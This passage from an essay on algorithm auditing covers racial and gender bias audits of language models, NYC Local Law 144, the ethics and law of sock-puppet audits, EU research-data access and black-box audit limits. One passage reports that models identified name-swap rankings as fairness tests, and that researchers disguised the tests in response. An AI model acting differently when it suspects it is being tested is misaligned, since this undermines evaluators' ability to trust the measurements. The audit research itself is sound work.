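Only pairs that received different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. McNemar's test asks whether such a split could be chance:

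χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is about the same as the 2.1 points Kline's team measured in large companies. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured white names. Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

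Gao's team suggests that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal. This is plausible, but only one model in the audit dates from 2023. The two Llama models also came out within months of each other and differ by almost three points, so release date cannot explain all the differences between models.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, and changed only the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

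None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the models shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often (−0.5 to 0.2). The researchers also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether the method could detect them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

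### Why the studies disagree

Some audits have found that models favour minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites several that found a penalty, including one in which models' advice disadvantaged names associated with racial minorities and women across 42 prompt templates.

Gao's audit provides the clearest evidence that the model version affects the results, because the direction of the gap changed while the prompt and résumés stayed the same. Many of the older studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so their findings may have been right at the time.

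The evidence on task format is more mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study of charitable aid by Lukk, in which the same models favoured minority claimants when they rated them one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring. After adding 12,000 applicant slots, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names in hiring as large as the largest Lukk reported for any group, but they could not rule it out in lending or triage. They also allowed ties, while Lukk's study forced the models to choose, so forced choices may have produced part of Lukk's result. Format cannot be the only reason results conflict, because earlier studies that presented applicants one at a time had already reached opposite results.

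Two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference. One initially appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points because the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. The effect fell to 0.01 points when the researchers compared similar applications. Two rewordings are too few to establish that wording never matters.

Results still differ somewhat even for the same model. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by a point in Gao's audit, but the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit showed no such preference on average. Averaging may have hidden Qwen's preference, or the different résumés and prompts may explain the discrepancy. These gaps are much smaller than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, who called back applicants with Black names a third less often than those with white names.

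### What changes with a machine as the subject

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without risking discovery. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the first version, so an auditor can compare its answers to both. Trials also cost little enough that auditors can vary the résumés from very weak to very strong and see whether the gap between the names changes direction, which answers much of Heckman's objection.

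The main weakness of both audits is their lack of realism. Gao required one-word answers and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. An employer's software might apply detailed criteria, compare hundreds of applicants and pass its results to a recruiter. Vohra and Ravikiran came a step closer to real use by having models submit decisions through a software command instead of text, and found no significant change. Their small test with reasoning turned on suggested an even smaller rating gap. Neither audit tested a commercial hiring product, such as Workday's screening software, the subject of a class action in California.

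A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names signalling different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore reflect identical qualifications rather than a response to being tested.

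The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of different quality. The models then identified it as a fairness test on their own only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question included that answer, they picked it 70% of the time, but they also picked it 74% of the time for sets with no racial contrast, so the question itself evidently prompts the answer. In the disguised rankings, being listed first gained an applicant 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race or gender the audit measured.

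Names are only one source of bias. The pain-management study cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect, and that résumés can reveal demographic identity even after names are removed. A name-swap test cannot detect either problem. It also cannot show whether a model picks good candidates, since a model that chose at random would treat every name alike. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) audits résumé screeners for competence as well as bias.

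### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits compare outcomes by race and gender and do not swap names on résumés.

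The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a tool passes 120 of 400 white men, or 30%, and 42 of 200 Black women, or 21%. If no group has a higher pass rate than white men, the ratio for Black women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the pass rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

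A rule that flags ratios below 0.8 would miss a good deal of discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, which falls below the threshold. Kline's team found a gap of 2.1 percentage points at a reply rate of about 24%, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.92. That would pass comfortably, although the experiment left little doubt that employers discriminated. A low ratio also does not prove unequal treatment, because real applicants in the two groups may differ in experience.

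Compliance is difficult to measure from outside because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not use a tool that the law covers, and an applicant usually cannot tell which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

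The law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller had called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The firm advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement of the law, which was still in force in mid-2026.

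## The ethics, law and data access behind an audit

Local Law 144 makes employers pay for an audit, but most algorithm auditors work without the company's agreement. They create fake users, take up other people's time and often break a website's terms of service. They defend these practices largely with arguments from social scientists who had earlier sent fake job applicants to employers.

### Deception without consent

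American research ethics draws heavily on the Belmont Report, which a government commission published in 1979. Under its principles, researchers should normally tell people about a study and get their consent. Auditors cannot do this, because an employer who knows that some résumés are part of a test will treat every applicant more carefully. The employers who discriminate most would also have the best reason to refuse consent.

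Sandvig and colleagues admit that audit studies waste innocent people's time and are usually designed to show that participants are behaving immorally or even criminally. They justify this by weighing the risks against the benefits, following the Belmont Report. An employer loses a few minutes on a fictitious résumé, while society gains evidence of discrimination that it could hardly get any other way.

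The Belmont Report sets three conditions for withholding information from participants. The deception must be truly necessary to the study, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and the researchers must have an adequate plan to debrief participants, where appropriate, and to tell them the results. Résumé experiments meet the first two conditions fairly easily. The third is harder to meet, and Sandvig and colleagues note that many published audits don't mention debriefing. Debriefing can also do harm, since an employer who learns that "Lakisha" was fictitious may start to doubt real applicants with similar names.

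A 2001 study of customer service went well past these limits. A business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants letters falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. Some owners became suspicious and complained. The dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued the professor and the university for libel and emotional distress. The letters exposed owners to much more than lost time, and learning how restaurants handle complaints was not important enough to justify that.

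### Who bears the cost of a sock puppet

Some algorithm audits are easier to defend than the experiments they copy because they don't waste people's time. When researchers put fictitious résumés into a language model, no recruiter has to read them. But on a live platform, fake accounts share the system with real users and advertisers.

Advertisers pay when a sock puppet sees their advertisements. The 1,120 simulated users that Morosini's team ran on X recorded about 200,000 exposures to posts. If one in 20 had been an advertisement, at a price of $5 per thousand views, the advertisers would have lost about $50 in total. Clicking on all 10,000 advertisements would have cost them $1,200 at the 12 cents per click that Lambrecht and Tucker paid on Facebook, so an auditor should program accounts not to click unless the study requires it.

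Fake accounts can also change what real people see. The 100,000 bots in the largest YouTube audit each watched 100 videos to establish a political leaning, for a total of ten million views. That was enough to raise the apparent popularity of obscure extremist videos unless YouTube filtered the views out. Sandvig and colleagues said it was unknown how much false data an auditor can inject before the algorithm itself changes, though they expected the size of the big platforms to make this manageable. A small marketplace has less protection. An account that reserves a hotel's last cheap room, even for a day, may send a real guest elsewhere.

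Audits that buy advertisements involve real people. To study race on Facebook, Ali's team uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, who did not know they were in an experiment. The risk to each voter was small, because seeing one more advertisement does little harm. A fictitious job advertisement would be harder to justify, since people might spend an evening applying, but auditors can avoid this problem by linking to a real vacancy.

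Recruiting volunteers removes the deception but creates a privacy problem. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a browser tool that recorded the personalised pages shown to people who had consented. The team limited it to a list of approved websites and drew up a form for justifying each addition. Even so, a volunteer's social media feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

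### Computer crime and terms of service

In the United States, the main legal threat came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors could argue that a website's terms define who has authorisation. On that reading, a researcher who broke the terms by opening a fake account was committing a federal crime.

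The legal risk looked real in 2014. A court had sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to three and a half years in prison after he used automated requests to collect data from AT&T's public website. An appeals court overturned the conviction that April because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. One member of Sandvig's team received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must never break a site's terms, so results obtained by breaking them could be impossible to publish in certain journals.

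In 2016 Sandvig, his co-author Karrie Karahalios, Alan Mislove, Christo Wilson and the publisher of *The Intercept* sued the US government. They argued that the law violated their freedom of speech because they could be punished for doing research. By the final ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the case concerned Mislove and Wilson's plan to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts.

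Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that any other reading would let private companies define crimes. Since the planned research was therefore legal under the Act, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects such audits. His ruling did not bind other courts, and it left companies free to close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

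The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. A person breaks this part of the Act by entering files or databases that are off limits to them. But the Court left open the question that matters most to auditors, which is whether a written rule can put information off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

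In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of the terms was not enough to justify charges under the CFAA. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to bring charges over a classic sock puppet audit, though a later administration can change the policy. Auditors could still face claims for breach of contract. In the same year, a federal court found that the analytics company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts, even though an appeals court had doubted that scraping public pages violated the CFAA. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) still describes the legal position as uncertain, and warns that crowdsourced audits may also break a platform's terms when volunteers use automated tools.

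### Bans and lawsuits

A platform can stop an audit without winning a lawsuit. In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them, along with the targeting information it displayed to users. That October, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop and delete the data, but they refused. In August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

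Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The agency publicly rejected that explanation, noting that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued, and the extension kept working because it ran on the volunteers' computers. But the team had lost the official data it needed for comparison.

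In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping its site and improperly using another organisation's login to a data service. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed the decision.

In November 2023 X also sued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in Texas. Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, refreshed its feed repeatedly, and published screenshots of the brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the pairings had appeared, but argued that Media Matters had manufactured them and misled readers about how common they were. The statistical objection is fair, because a single account built to find a problem can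 show that the problem is possible but not how often users encounter it. Whether an auditor should be liable for damages for overstating a finding is a separate question. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. By then Media Matters had laid off staff, which it blamed on its legal costs.

Legal access to data was shrinking too. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X.

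### Access by right in the European Union

Researchers in the United States mostly depend on platforms to tolerate their audits. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the very large platforms and search engines that the Act covers. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots.

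The right comes in two forms, and both are separate from the yearly compliance audit.

| Provision | Who examines the platform | What they can obtain | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Data that users can already see | The platform |
| Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at universities and other research organisations | Internal data needed to study a "systemic risk" | A national regulator |
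| Compliance audit, Article 37 | A firm that the platform hires and pays | Whatever the firm needs to check the platform against its legal duties | The Act obliges the platform to cooperate |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Platforms must publish the compliance auditors' reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Researchers using Article 40 can choose their own questions and publish the answers.

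Non-public data could include what individual users saw, how the platform profiled them and the results of the company's own experiments. Those results would be especially valuable because a company's randomised test can be much better than anything an outsider can build, as Twitter's control group showed. The rules for requesting such data date from July 2025, and the application portal opened that October.

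Applicants must be free of commercial interests, protect the data to a recognised security standard, and show that they cannot get the data elsewhere. They need not be based in the EU. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each, and Ireland's regulator handles most applications because so many companies have their European headquarters there. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a September 2026 conference talk by Katrin Weller, reports that regulators had asked applicants several rounds of questions and had not yet approved any requests for non-public data.

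*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* predicted in 2025 that the first requests would be slow, partly because researchers, regulators and platforms would describe the same data in different terms. A more basic difficulty is that applicants must say exactly which data they need without knowing what the company holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) says this will probably lead to more refusals. The platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far. The Act also does not define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to offer only predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated figures.

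Researchers have been able to request public data from platforms since 2023. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and the data they receive differs from what ordinary users see. An auditor who relies on this data could therefore be measuring what the platform's research interface returns rather than what its feed shows users.

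The Commission has begun to enforce the right. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its application process was needlessly difficult. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X then had six months to carry them out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so the effect on researchers will not be clear before 2027. Meta's case has moved more slowly on data access. The commitments that the Commission made binding on Meta in November 2026 concern how users report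 illegal content and appeal against moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

### The 2020 election experiments at Meta

Before researchers had any legal right to internal data, the most ambitious way to get it was to work with a company. For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) collaborated with 17 outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. The company did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. But Meta's employees ran the experiments and handled the raw data.

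In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one from late September to late December. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. *Science* published the results in July 2023. Meta cited them and the project's other early papers as further evidence that its platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

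Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could ask only about data and experiments they knew were possible, and they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible.

In a 2024 dispute over the experiment, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of them designed to reduce misinformation. They calculated that users' views of untrustworthy news fell by at least 24% while the changes were in force. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed partly with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

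Suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of the ranked feed and 4.5% of the chronological feed, a gap of half a percentage point. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, to about 3%, and don't change the chronological feed, the gap triples to 1.5 points. A reader would conclude that ranking protects users from misinformation far more than it usually does.

Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison was valid for the feeds as they were during the study, and that their paper had cautioned that results might differ at another time or with another algorithm. They are right that the emergency changes do not undo the random assignment, but the changes do limit how far the results apply to Meta's ordinary feed, particularly the finding that ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. Their effect on the null result for polarisation is harder to guess. Outsiders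 cannot settle the question by repeating the experiment with the normal algorithm, because only Meta can run it.

### How much access an auditor needs

Bekavac and Mayer observe that auditors with black-box access can show that a system behaves in a certain way but usually not why. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that an auditor who can only try inputs may also miss rare failures. If a system goes wrong on one input in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. With access to a model's internal workings, an auditor can search for such failures directly. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material beyond the model itself, such as its training data, its documentation and the company's own test results.

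Outside audits are also slow. In *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out that researchers needed eight years to get from Sweeney's first evidence of skewed advertising in 2013 to a test that could rule out job qualifications as the explanation. Each step required a new method, and the last one works only for job advertisements. Browser extensions can't record what people see in a phone app, which is how 98.3% of Facebook's users reach it.

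Black-box audits are still useful. Ali's team showed from outside the company that Facebook's delivery was skewed, which is enough to start a lawsuit or a regulatory inquiry. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that auditors can do meaningful work with restricted access, although a platform's support makes precise and causal findings much more feasible. More access does not always help. The code X published in 2025 lacked the model and weights that determine the ranking, so reading it could not replace tests of the feed.

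Companies object that wider access would endanger users' privacy. They have a precedent in Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. The objection is strongest for private messages and individual browsing records, and weak for totals or the results of internal experiments. Bruns notes that the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers also sell it to customers.

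The second objection concerns trade secrets. A company's ranking model is valuable, and spammers could exploit its details. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The regulator then decides. This process is a reasonable safeguard as long as platforms do not raise the objection every time.

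Imana and colleagues propose an audit designed to meet both objections. The auditor submits a test item, such as a job advertisement, and a list of people whose sex or race the auditor knows. The platform calculates how relevant its algorithm considers the item to each person, adds random noise and returns only the distribution of scores. The auditor then compares the groups. The code, the model and the individual scores stay with the company.

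The noise follows a standard called differential privacy. If D and D′ are two lists that differ in one person, the platform's answer M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible answers S. A small ε means that one person's data hardly affects the answer. With ε = 0.1, including that person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The price is a larger sample. For one measure of fairness in job advertising, Imana and colleagues calculate that the auditor would need about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many. An audit that needed 1,000 people without the noise would need about 4,000 with it, which is hardly a burden on a platform with millions of users.

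The proposal has not been tested on a real platform. It examines only the relevance score, so it would miss a skew that arises because advertisers pay more to reach women, the explanation Lambrecht and Tucker favoured for their STEM advertisement. The auditor also has to trust that the scores come from the system the public uses. Researchers could check this from outside with sock puppets and paid advertisements, provided the platform's terms allow them to keep using these methods.
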